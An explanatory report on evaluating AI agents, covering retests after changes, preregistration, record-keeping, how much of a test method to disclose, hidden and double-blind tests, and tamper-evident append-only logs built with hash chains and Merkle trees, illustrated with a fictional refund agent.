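The size of a change to an agent is a poor guide to how much it affects the original evaluation. Raising a refund limit from £50 to £5,000 probably does not affect how well the agent looks up orders, but a single mistake can then cost a hundred times as much. Access to email lets strangers send the model instructions, which the original test may never have tried. Even a reworded prompt can lower performance, and a new model puts every finding about the agent's behaviour in doubt.

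Testing only the part that changed is often not enough. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future international standard on AI testing, explains that engineers can often manage a complex system by testing its parts separately and then together. This is difficult with AI because a model's behavior and its effects on the surrounding software are hard to predict. NIST also notes that some systems keep learning. For example, a refund agent that keeps notes on past customers changes a little with every conversation, even if nobody edits it.

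A short retest can rule out large problems while missing smaller ones that still matter. Suppose the shop rewrites the prompt, and the evaluator runs 60 new, independent scenarios without seeing an improper refund. An agent that made improper refunds 5% of the time would pass all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the retest is good evidence against an error rate that high. An agent with a 1% rate would pass with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. At 10,000 refunds a month, a 1% rate means about 100 improper payments a month.

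Unannounced changes by a model provider need a different check. The Network suggests comparing results on the exploratory tasks with the developer's published scores to detect whether the provider is serving the model badly. The shop could repeat a small fixed set of scenarios every week for the same reason. In a NIST report on AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say that best practices and validated methods for such monitoring are still at an early stage.

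### Filing the plan before the results

An evaluator that keeps a complete record can still make an agent look better than it is by choosing what to measure after seeing the results. Preregistration guards against this by having the evaluator fix and file its plan before seeing any results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a step-by-step protocol for preregistering AI evaluations.

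Carro and colleagues draw on medicine, where most jurisdictions require researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials in advance. Drug developers had often hidden or played down evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. The team argues that AI companies have a similar incentive to report only favourable benchmarks or the most flattering measure. The evidence that preregistration reduces false positives comes from other fields. The team applies its protocol to six AI cases, but these examples cannot show how much selective reporting it would prevent.

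Under the protocol, the evaluator sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan and registers it before going further. The evaluator may change the plan and return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. It then documents and justifies the change so that readers can compare the report with the original plan.

Suppose the plan for the refund agent allows 20 steps per run. During debugging, the evaluator finds that orders with two delivery addresses take at least 26 steps, so those scenarios are impossible to complete. A useful entry would include the old limit, the new limit of 40, the reason, the date, the name of the person who approved the change, and whether anyone had seen final results by then. The evaluator keeps the original plan on file. If it finds the problem only after the final runs, it can rerun the test with the new limit and report both scores.

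An evaluator that tunes its prompts cannot name the best one in advance, but it can preregister the search by stating how many prompts it will try, on which tasks, and how it will choose between them. A filed plan does not prove that no testing came before it, since an evaluator could try several designs and then register the most favourable. An auditor would want to know when the evaluator first had access to the agent, and whether anyone could have altered the date on the plan.

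### How laboratories correct their records

Testing laboratories have long had rules for corrections and for departures from their methods. ISO/IEC 17025 (2017), the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires records that would let someone repeat the work, if possible, under conditions close to the original. The records should also help identify what affected the result and its uncertainty. Staff must record observations and calculations as they make them, and the record must name who did the work and who checked it. A laboratory may depart from its method only if it has documented, justified and authorised the departure and the customer has accepted it.

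Staff may correct a record but may not overwrite it. The laboratory keeps both the original and the amended data, and records what changed, when, and who changed it. If the laboratory amends a report it has already issued, it identifies the change, gives the reason where appropriate, and refers to the original report.

The Network's guidance is much more specific about AI models, but it has no comparable rule on corrections. An evaluator could find a grading bug, document it as the guidance recommends, and still overwrite the old scores with the new ones. The guidance also does not recommend recording who ran and checked the test, or specify how long to keep the logs.

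The laboratory standard requires a report to identify the item under test unambiguously and to state that the results relate only to that item. A laboratory can identify a helmet by its serial number, but an AI evaluator has to list the agent's whole configuration. Even then, the test may be impossible to repeat because providers withdraw old models. In that case the evaluator's original records are the only evidence left, much as they are when a laboratory pulls a steel bar until it snaps.

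### Recording who decided what

A complete set of run logs still would not explain why the shop chose a £50 limit, or who would notice if the agent began to overpay. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a framework that examines how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as how the system performs. They set five requirements for such work. It should:

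- assess both the process and its outcomes;
- cover every stage of the system's life and everyone it involves, including the people it affects;
- give assessors clear instructions;
- produce concrete recommendations for improvement;
- have evidence that it is usable and effective.

The prototype starts with a matrix showing who is responsible for what at each stage. Assessors use an interview guide to ask each group whether it carried out its responsibilities, then grade the process and its results against a rubric of good practice. They report their findings and recommendations in a template borrowed from accounting.

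Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the framework was comprehensive, usable in different organisations, and able to find problems specific to each system. They also saw a need for flexibility and good timing.

The evidence is thin, because the researchers applied their framework to only two systems, and neither appears to be an AI agent. They did not test whether a better process causes better results, and they call for larger and longer studies. They also use "third-party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include another department of the same company. Their interviews would still give a shop the names of the people who set the refund limit and the people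 who are supposed to watch the payments, which run logs cannot provide.

### One agent, two records

Suppose an evaluator tests the refund agent in May 2026 and again in September, after the provider updates the model. The evaluator runs the agent three times on each of 200 final scenarios and counts a scenario as passed only if the agent follows the shop's policy all three times. All details in this record are fictional.

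| Field | First test, May | Retest, September |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | R-014 | R-022, with a link to R-014 |
| Claim under test | The agent follows the refund policy and pays no more than £50 without human approval | Unchanged |
| Plan | Filed on 1 May, before access to the agent | New plan, filed on 14 September |
| Pass mark | Lower end of the 95% interval above 85% | Unchanged |
| Agent configuration | A-1 | A-2 |
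| Model | Model M, 2 March version | Model M, 1 September version |
| Provider | Provider P, full precision | Unchanged; the evaluator confirmed the precision again |
| Scaffold and prompt | Commit 7c1e90a; prompt version 12 | Unchanged |
| Tools and memory | Order lookup, payments, customer messages; memory empty at the start of each run | Unchanged |
| Permissions | Refunds up to £50 without approval; no access to email | Unchanged |
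| Model settings | Zero randomness, medium reasoning, limits of 40,000 tokens and 40 steps | The provider no longer lets users set the randomness; the rest is unchanged |
| Safeguards | Provider's defaults, on | On, but the provider has updated them |
| Test version | 1-A, commit 52fb3d8 | Unchanged |
| Test environment | Copy of the 28 April order database, fresh for each run; Model C, 10 January version, plays the customer | Unchanged |
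| Division of scenarios | 5 exploratory, 55 tuning, 200 final; small tuning set because only the grader needed tuning | Same 200 final scenarios; no tuning |
| Grader | Database check of payments; Model J, 5 February version, reads the conversation with rubric version 3 | Unchanged |
| Check on the grader | Agreed with a person on 96 of 100 conversations | Agreed on 94 of 100 new conversations |
| Discarded configurations | Rubric versions 1 and 2, which penalised polite refusals | None |
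| Runs started | 30 debugging, 110 tuning, 607 final; 7 final runs failed because of provider errors, and the evaluator repeated them as planned | 15 debugging, 604 final; 4 failures and repeats |
| Departures from the plan | 6 May: R. Shah approved a rise in the step limit from 20 to 40, before any final run | None |
| Logs | Task and judge logs for all 747 runs | Task and judge logs for all 619 runs |
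| Result | 184 of 200 (92%); interval 87.4–95.0% | 174 of 200 (87%); interval 81.6–91.0% |
| Conclusion | Meets the pass mark | Does not meet the pass mark |
| People and dates | L. Novak ran the test on 7–9 May; R. Shah checked it on 12 May | L. Novak, 15–17 September; R. Shah, 21 September |
| Corrections | 20 May: R. Shah corrected the score from 183 to 184 after finding a grading error; the original remains on file | None |

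The shop edited nothing, but the provider updated the model's version, removed a setting and changed its safeguards, so the evaluator cannot tell from these results alone what caused the lower score. The evaluator had to check the grader again, because a grader that was accurate on the old model's messages may misread the new one's. Using the same scenarios makes the two tests comparable, provided that neither the shop nor the provider has seen them in the meantime.

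The results for individual scenarios are better evidence of whether the agent changed than the overlap between the two intervals. Between May and September, 15 scenarios went from passing to failing and 5 went from failing to passing. If the update had made no difference, each of these 20 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

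The evaluator can then read the logs of the 15 new failures. If 11 of them involve a customer pleading for an exception to the policy, the shop could send those requests to a person or keep using the March version of the model as long as the provider offers it.

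## How much of the method should be disclosed?

After two tests of the fictional refund agent, the evaluator has 200 final scenarios and the logs of 1,366 runs on file. If it publishes everything, the provider's next model may be trained on the scenarios, and a third test would then show little. If it publishes only the two scores, 92% and 87%, outsiders cannot interpret them.

### What readers need the method for

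OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The models had to pick a single right answer to each question. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every right answer. On that version, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the single-answer version may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI's report named the format but did not explain how it might affect the result.

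A missing comparison can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

A reader needs fairly little information to interpret a score, such as the format, the number of tasks, the margin of error and how humans performed. Comparing two reports also requires the settings used in each test. Repeating a test or finding a mistake in its grading requires the tasks, prompts, code and logs. Those details can also do the most harm if misused, so evaluators disagree far more about disclosing them than about disclosing what a reader needs to interpret a score.

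### Why evaluators hold details back

Test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them, a problem researchers call contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Xu and colleagues (2024) that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models and when more of the test leaks. Much contamination is accidental, because developers collect training text from the public internet. A developer can also train to the test deliberately, even without the exact questions, by using published ones to generate thousands of similar examples.

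Some tests are dangerous to publish. A good test question about biological weapons may contain part of the instructions for making one, and a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards shows other people how to do it.

The remaining reason to withhold details is to protect trade secrets. A developer wants to protect its model's weights and the code that runs the model. Evaluators have secrets too, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. This reason is the easiest to abuse, because an evaluator could hide a weak method by calling it proprietary.

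These reasons call for withholding material from different people. The public should not see a working attack on a model's safeguards, but the developer has to see it to fix the problem. An ordinary test question that the evaluator wants to reuse should be kept mainly from the developer. An evaluator that only marks each file as more or less sensitive would therefore send some files to the wrong people.

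### The Canadian proposal

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the federal department ISED, proposed a way to sort this out in 2026, in a series of posts by members of the international network. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible by default, with more detail for systems that could do more harm. At minimum, evaluators should disclose:

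- the purpose of the measurement and the uses it applies to;
- what they measured and how;
- the model or system they tested, and its settings;
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty;
- any potential conflicts of interest.

ISED also wants evaluators to give reasons for their choices. If they used an AI grader, for example, they should disclose its version and prompt, and how far people checked its work.

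The proposal then distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result but not enough to misuse the system. Trusted bodies, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including weaknesses, to improve their systems.

An evaluator that withholds something should offer a substitute. For a dangerous dataset, ISED suggests that the evaluator explain how it built and validated the dataset, and provide descriptive data and possibly invented examples. For an attack on a model's safeguards, the evaluator could publish a general description that does not let readers work out the technique.

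To address contamination, ISED proposes that evaluators publish part of a test and keep the rest secret as a control. Suppose the refund evaluator writes 400 new scenarios, publishes 300 at random and withholds 100. A year later, an agent handles 276 of the public ones (92%) and 78 of the secret ones (78%). The 14-point gap has a 95% interval of about 5 to 23 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent has probably benefited from training on the public scenarios, and 78% is the better estimate of how it would handle new ones. ISED thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk of contamination substantially, but how much is still an open question.

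The proposal is voluntary and leaves some difficult cases unresolved. The shop that uses the refund agent and the shop's insurer are not governments or oversight bodies, so they would get only the public version, though both may need more. A contract could give them confidential access to the full results, but a small shop is unlikely to have the bargaining power to negotiate such a contract.

The proposal also relies on trusted bodies to check what the public cannot see, but these bodies may be secretive too. In November 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides had reached an agreement in September after a freedom-of-information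 lawsuit.

### Checklists and templates for reports

Members of the international network agree that evaluators should explain their methods and that report templates help, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They also agree that a report should describe each evaluation separately and make its main findings clear to non-specialists. They have not agreed on how flexible templates should be. ISED points evaluators to a template from CAISI in the US and expects such templates to become more common, but warns that very rigid ones could encourage gaming.

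McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed public checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the test and its grading, how the evaluator got the best performance out of the model, the results, the human or other comparison, and the conclusions. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its fuller standard.

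One criterion covers what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the evaluator decided this before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer in which a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the AI lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only minor evidence that it has them, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work.

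STREAM also allows developers to withhold sensitive details. A report must include at least one sample question and answer, but it may redact dangerous parts if readers can still see how hard the task is. The developer can give other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The report then loses no points for omitting them. Readers still have to trust the independent body, but they don't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

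Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini on theirs. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the tally, at least one developer had partly or fully met the standard, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the developer elicited the model's best performance, or a description of what results would prove its conclusions wrong.

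The graders had all helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before it existed. However, two of the graders assessed most tests independently, and the companies could challenge the results. STREAM scores cover only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report describes it fully. That is reasonable for a disclosure standard, but buyers could easily misunderstand it.

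### How complete is the public record?

Forms like STREAM depend on someone filling them in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built software that collects published results, matches different names for the same model or test, and shows what is missing. Readers can choose a plain-language summary or a technical view. Each score links to the exact part of the test and the scoring rule behind it. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can find that this is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version from one particular source.

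The software covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955). Reuel and colleagues found large gaps:

| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Basic settings needed to repeat a test | At least one missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Token limit | Missing for 95.6% |
| Randomness setting | Missing for 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan and limits, for agent tests | Missing for 100% |
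| Documentation of the benchmark itself | Median of 10.7% complete |
| Number of parties that reported a result | Only one for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |

In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside parties disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for the number of questions in each test.

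The figures cover only what the software could find in its sources, so they probably overstate the gaps. A developer may have published its token limit in a PDF that the software did not read. The documentation figure equals about three of 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description that the software could use, so the typical benchmark started with most fields empty. Even so, a buyer who looks up an agent's score in the usual public places will rarely find the settings alongside it.

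Outside evaluators can help by publishing their own reports. SecureBio has done this for models it tested before release, such as GPT-5.5, so readers do not have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish about its findings.

### What can outsiders check in a secret test?

In July 2026, NIST began a public experiment with hidden test data, the AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE). Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST tests the models in an isolated environment and publishes the scores, so the developers never receive the questions. NIST's (2026) road map, published on 24 July, describes four phases, which start with a very small number of outside tests and models and may reach hundreds of tasks. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement.

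The first three tests require models to interpret images, and none involves an agent. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny devices that trap single electrons), 10,000 on human genome data and 3,000 on public safety incidents. In August 2026, the results covered one unnamed "example model".

Outsiders cannot see the questions, but they can read how NIST made and scored them. In the quantum dot test, the model looks at an image and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. According to the specification from NIST (2026), software based on the physics of the devices produced the correct labels, and four experts independently inspected them. The score is the average squared error:

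C = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (outputᵢⱼ − labelᵢⱼ)² ÷ 3

Here n is the number of images, i stands for an image and j for one of the three states. This is enough to work out how a model would do without looking at the images. If it always gave each state a probability of one-third, and the correct label gave one state a probability of 1, its error on each image would be ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) ÷ 3, or about 0.22. If some labels were less certain, its error would be lower. NIST's *AITE Test Results* give the example model an error of 0.27, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.30, so it did worse than a model that always gave the three states equal probabilities.

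The genome result is similar. The model has to decide whether a set of genetic variants is correct, and the score combines its rates of false positives and false negatives. If the two count equally, as the name "average error rate" suggests, a model that always gave the same answer would have an error rate of 50%. The example model did worse, at 56%, with an interval of about 55% to 57%. A reader can therefore tell that a model has failed without seeing the questions, as long as the evaluator publishes the formula.

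Readers cannot check from the specification whether the labels are right, or whether the hidden images closely resemble public ones. Researchers found the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench because they could read them, and a secret test with the same faults might stay in use for years. A second expert body with access to the items could look for such errors. The evaluator could also publish items when it retires them, so that outsiders can check its past work. It can publish a cryptographic hash of a secret test in advance to show that it did not change the test after seeing the results. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a related method, in which the evaluator publishes a sensitive test with its answers hashed.

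### Hiding the questions from the developer

A secret test does not stay fully secret if the evaluator runs it on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and promises not to keep logs. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a technical alternative, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

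The test takes place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software running inside it, and the developer and evaluator both check that it matches the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each side reviews the other's code. If some of the code is secret, the software confirms that it uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed should see them.

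AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used the method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used questions of its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. (OpenMined is the non-profit that makes the software.)

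The pilot did not fully achieve its aim. Trask and colleagues explain that rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code could not be inspected or checked against the approved list. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The method is meant to protect users from a cloud company, provided it does not collude with the chip maker. Here the cloud company was also the developer, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent.

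Agents would be harder to test this way. Because the enclave restricts outgoing data, it would probably need to contain copies of the refund agent's order database and payment system, as well as the simulated customer. The computing adds less than 5% to the cost, and Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review. CAISI has begun a project with OpenMined on confidential evaluation, and NIST expects the project to inform voluntary standards.

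### Do disclosure rules improve ratings?

Credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's and S&P, are a useful precedent. They grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually pays for the grade, and investors who paid nothing rely on it. In the United States, agencies that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish a description of their methods, and three SEC rules add further duties:

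- Rule 17g-2 requires agencies to keep records of how they arrived at their ratings, generally for three years.
- Rule 17g-7 requires a public form with each rating that gives the version of the method, its main assumptions and its limits. Agencies must also publish the history of their ratings free of charge, though they may delay entries by 12 months if the issuer paid for the rating and by 24 months otherwise.
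- Rule 17g-8 requires agencies to promptly publish material changes to their methods, with the reasons and the likely effect on current ratings. They must also disclose significant errors in a method that could change current ratings.

AI evaluators could adopt most of this without revealing test questions, and some already publish part of it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, lists its test versions, retired tests, and prompt templates on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

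It is less clear that such rules make ratings more accurate. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate or informative after the 2010 law that led to many of the current rules. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades than before. But the study is weak evidence about disclosure in either direction, because the main disclosure duties in Rules 17g-7 and 17g-8 took effect only in June 2015, after it came out. Its results reflect the law's other effects, such as greater legal risk for the agencies.

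Credit ratings show why publishing a method is not enough. Griffin and Tang examined 916 complex securities from before the financial crisis in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They found that a leading agency had often adjusted its model's results in the issuer's favour, and that the securities with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An investor who had studied the model would have misunderstood how the agency reached those grades. An AI evaluator that publishes its protocol therefore also needs records showing that it followed the protocol.

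Publishing old credit ratings is useful because investors can compare them with later defaults. Evaluators of AI agents have no equivalent yet, because an agent may change within months and no one keeps a shared record of which tested agents later caused losses. An evaluator could still publish every finding it has issued, including those it later withdrew, so that buyers can compare them with any failures that become public.

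### Who should receive what

The table applies these arguments to AI agents. The three audiences and several of the substitutes come from ISED, and the independent statement comes from McCaslin and colleagues. The other entries are suggestions. A buyer or insurer that signs a confidentiality agreement could receive some of the material listed for trusted bodies.

| Item | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer | What the evaluator owes if it withholds the item |
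|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, claim under test, pass mark and conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No good reason to withhold |
| Scoring formula, number of tasks and runs, and uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No good reason to withhold |
| Changes to the method, corrections and withdrawn findings | Yes | Yes | Yes | A general description if the details are dangerous |
| Model version, settings, tools and permissions | Yes, except security details | Yes | Yes | A configuration number and a list of the missing fields |
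| Grading instructions | Yes, unless they reveal answers | Yes | Same as the public | The grader's rate of agreement with people |
| Ordinary test items still in use | A few samples | Yes, under controls | Same as the public | How the evaluator made and checked the items, and the number of each type |
| Retired test items | Yes, unless dangerous | Yes | Yes, unless dangerous | The reason for retiring them and a redacted sample |
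| Dangerous test items | A redacted sample | Only vetted people who need them | Only what it needs to fix a problem | A statement from an independent body that has examined them |
| Successful attacks on safeguards | A general description | Yes, under controls | Yes, in detail | The type of attack and how often it worked |
| Full run logs | Only logs that reveal no live items or personal data | Yes, under controls | Logs of failures, without live items where possible | The result of each scenario in each run, under a code number |
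| Model weights and private code | No | Only if a finding depends on them | Already has its own | A statement of what the evaluator could and could not inspect |

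## How does an append-only record work?

An append-only record lets people add entries and makes it possible to detect any later change or removal. Engineers have long used such records to protect websites and software. One would also help an evaluator that has to convince a government institute in December that its logs from May are unaltered. The evaluator holds the originals and could have deleted a bad run or changed a grade. A date on the file proves little, because whoever controls the computer can change the date too.

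### From a fingerprint to a chain

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), which proposes hashing the logs of how developers train models, notes that changing one bit of a log produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

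A hash exposes a change to a file only if the reader has the original hash for comparison. If only the evaluator holds the file and the hash, it can edit the file and recompute the hash. It therefore has to give the hash to someone else, who can use a digital signature to confirm whose hash it is. The evaluator signs the hash with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that hash.

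A hash chain extends this protection to a whole history. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 3 records a failed refund, and the evaluator later changes it to a success. The hash of entry 3 no longer matches the copy in entry 4, so the evaluator has to rewrite entry 4, then entry 5, and so on to the end. The final hash then differs from the one the evaluator gave to outsiders. But to check one early entry, a reader has to work through every later link, and there may be a million.

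### A tree of eight run logs

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives exact rules for building one. With eight run logs, for example, the evaluator hashes each log, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| One log each | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |
| Two logs each | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
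| Four logs each | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Root | H1–8 |

The hash of a log d is HASH(0 ‖ d), where ‖ means joining two strings. The hash above any two others, left and right, is HASH(1 ‖ left ‖ right). Without the 0 and 1 as markers, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a log.

Suppose the institute has the root, and the evaluator gives it log 3. To prove that log 3 belongs to the record, the evaluator also supplies three hashes, H4, H1–2 and H5–8, which are called an inclusion proof. The institute hashes log 3 to get H3 and combines it with H4 to get H3–4. It combines that with H1–2 to get H1–4, and then with H5–8 to get a root. If this matches the root it already has, log 3 is in the record and nobody has altered it. The institute does not see any of the other seven logs.

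Doubling the number of logs in the tree adds one hash to the proof. Proving that one log is among the 1,366 from the two tests of the refund agent would take at most 11 hashes. With a million logs, it would take at most 20, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, cites earlier work in which a record of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes.

A consistency proof shows that the evaluator has only added entries. Suppose the evaluator gave the institute the root after four logs, H1–4, and now presents the root for all eight. It also supplies the hash H5–8. The institute combines the old root with H5–8 and checks that the result equals the new root. If the evaluator had changed log 2, the two would not match. One hash is enough because the old root is part of the new tree. Going from five logs to eight takes four hashes. H1–4 and H5 rebuild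 the old root, and adding H6 and H7–8 rebuilds the new one. For a record that now has n entries, a proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

The record's operator regularly signs a tree head, which states the root, the number of entries and the time. An outside witness keeps the last tree head it saw and signs the next one only after checking a consistency proof between them. The witness does not need to see any logs, so even an evaluator with highly sensitive tests can use a witness.

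The cryptography is the strongest part of the arrangement. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) puts the chance of undetected tampering at no more than N × 2^−κ, where N is the number of entries and κ is the strength of the hash function in bits. For a million entries and a strength of 128 bits, that is about 1 in 3 × 10³². But the bound holds only if someone outside the evaluator has kept the roots, because an evaluator that never shares its tree heads can quickly rebuild the whole tree without being detected.

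### Where such records are in use

The largest example is Certificate Transparency. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certification authority, which could mistakenly give a criminal a certificate for a bank's website. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, which return signed timestamps, and browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks one. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. Logging makes a wrong certificate much harder to hide, although an authority can still issue one. The system now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History*.

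Laurie and colleagues' version 2.0, RFC 9162, is only experimental. (RFCs are the numbered documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.) *Reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025), a thread on the project's mailing list, shows that software for the older version and for a newer interface was available that year.

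Sigstore, an open-source project, does something similar for software. When a developer signs a new release, Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the file's hash. Users can check that a download matches the recorded hash, and developers can look for signatures they never made. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) concludes from Sigstore that signatures are useful in practice only when people can establish who signed and can monitor a public record.

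Trusted timestamps, which RFC 3161 defines, are simpler than an append-only record. The evaluator sends a hash of a file to a time-stamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time and never sees the file. The evaluator could use this to show that its test plan existed on 1 May. But the timestamps aren't linked to each other, so the evaluator could also timestamp five different plans and later show only the one that suited it.

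The most general design is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes it, and the IETF published it on its standards track as RFC 9943 in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which must also be in the record. It then adds the statement and returns a receipt, a signed inclusion proof that people can check offline. If the content is too large or sensitive to send, the issuer can register only its hash.

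An issuer can correct a statement by registering a new one about the same subject. If the evaluator of the refund agent first registered a score of 183 out of 200 and then a correction to 184, readers would find both. Birkholz and colleagues allow one exception to the append-only rule. If someone steals a service's signing key, the service may roll its record back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. Honest issuers might then have to register again any statements they had registered after that point.

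None of these four systems appears to be a routine part of AI evaluation yet. SCITT's published use cases all concern software, though its examples of statements include test results and audit reports. Most of the AI proposals from 2026 record something other than an evaluator's tests. *Right to History* and *Agent Flight Recorder* concern what agents do when they use tools, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* covers a local record of AI policy decisions with no outside witnesses. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* combines secure hardware, an append-only log and trusted timestamps for an AI that grades grant applications. The closest example is Attestable Audits, a 2025 prototype from Cambridge whose design includes publishing benchmark results to a transparency log.

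### Committing to a secret test

To publish the hash of a secret test safely, the evaluator first creates a salt, which is a long random number. Before the first run, it publishes

C = HASH(salt ‖ test file).

When the evaluator retires the test, it publishes the file and the salt. Anyone can then recompute the hash C and compare it with the recorded value. The evaluator cannot substitute an easier test, because it would have to find another file and salt with the same hash.

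The salt prevents a developer from guessing the answer key. Suppose the evaluator commits to a key for ten scenarios, and each answer is either "pay" or "refuse". There are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible keys. Without a salt, a developer could hash them all instantly and see which one matches. With a random 256-bit salt, the developer would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible.

To reveal one scenario at a time, the evaluator can build a Merkle tree from the 200 scenarios and publish only the root. If a customer disputes the result of scenario 17, the evaluator can release that scenario with at most eight hashes, and the other 199 stay secret. Each scenario needs its own salt, because the proof for scenario 17 includes the hash of scenario 18.

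*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests another use. A developer could publish the hash of a private benchmark and use it to show that two of its models were evaluated on the same test, without releasing the questions. The paper points out that a score on an unknown test is meaningless by itself, and suggests that the developer also prove some facts about the dataset.

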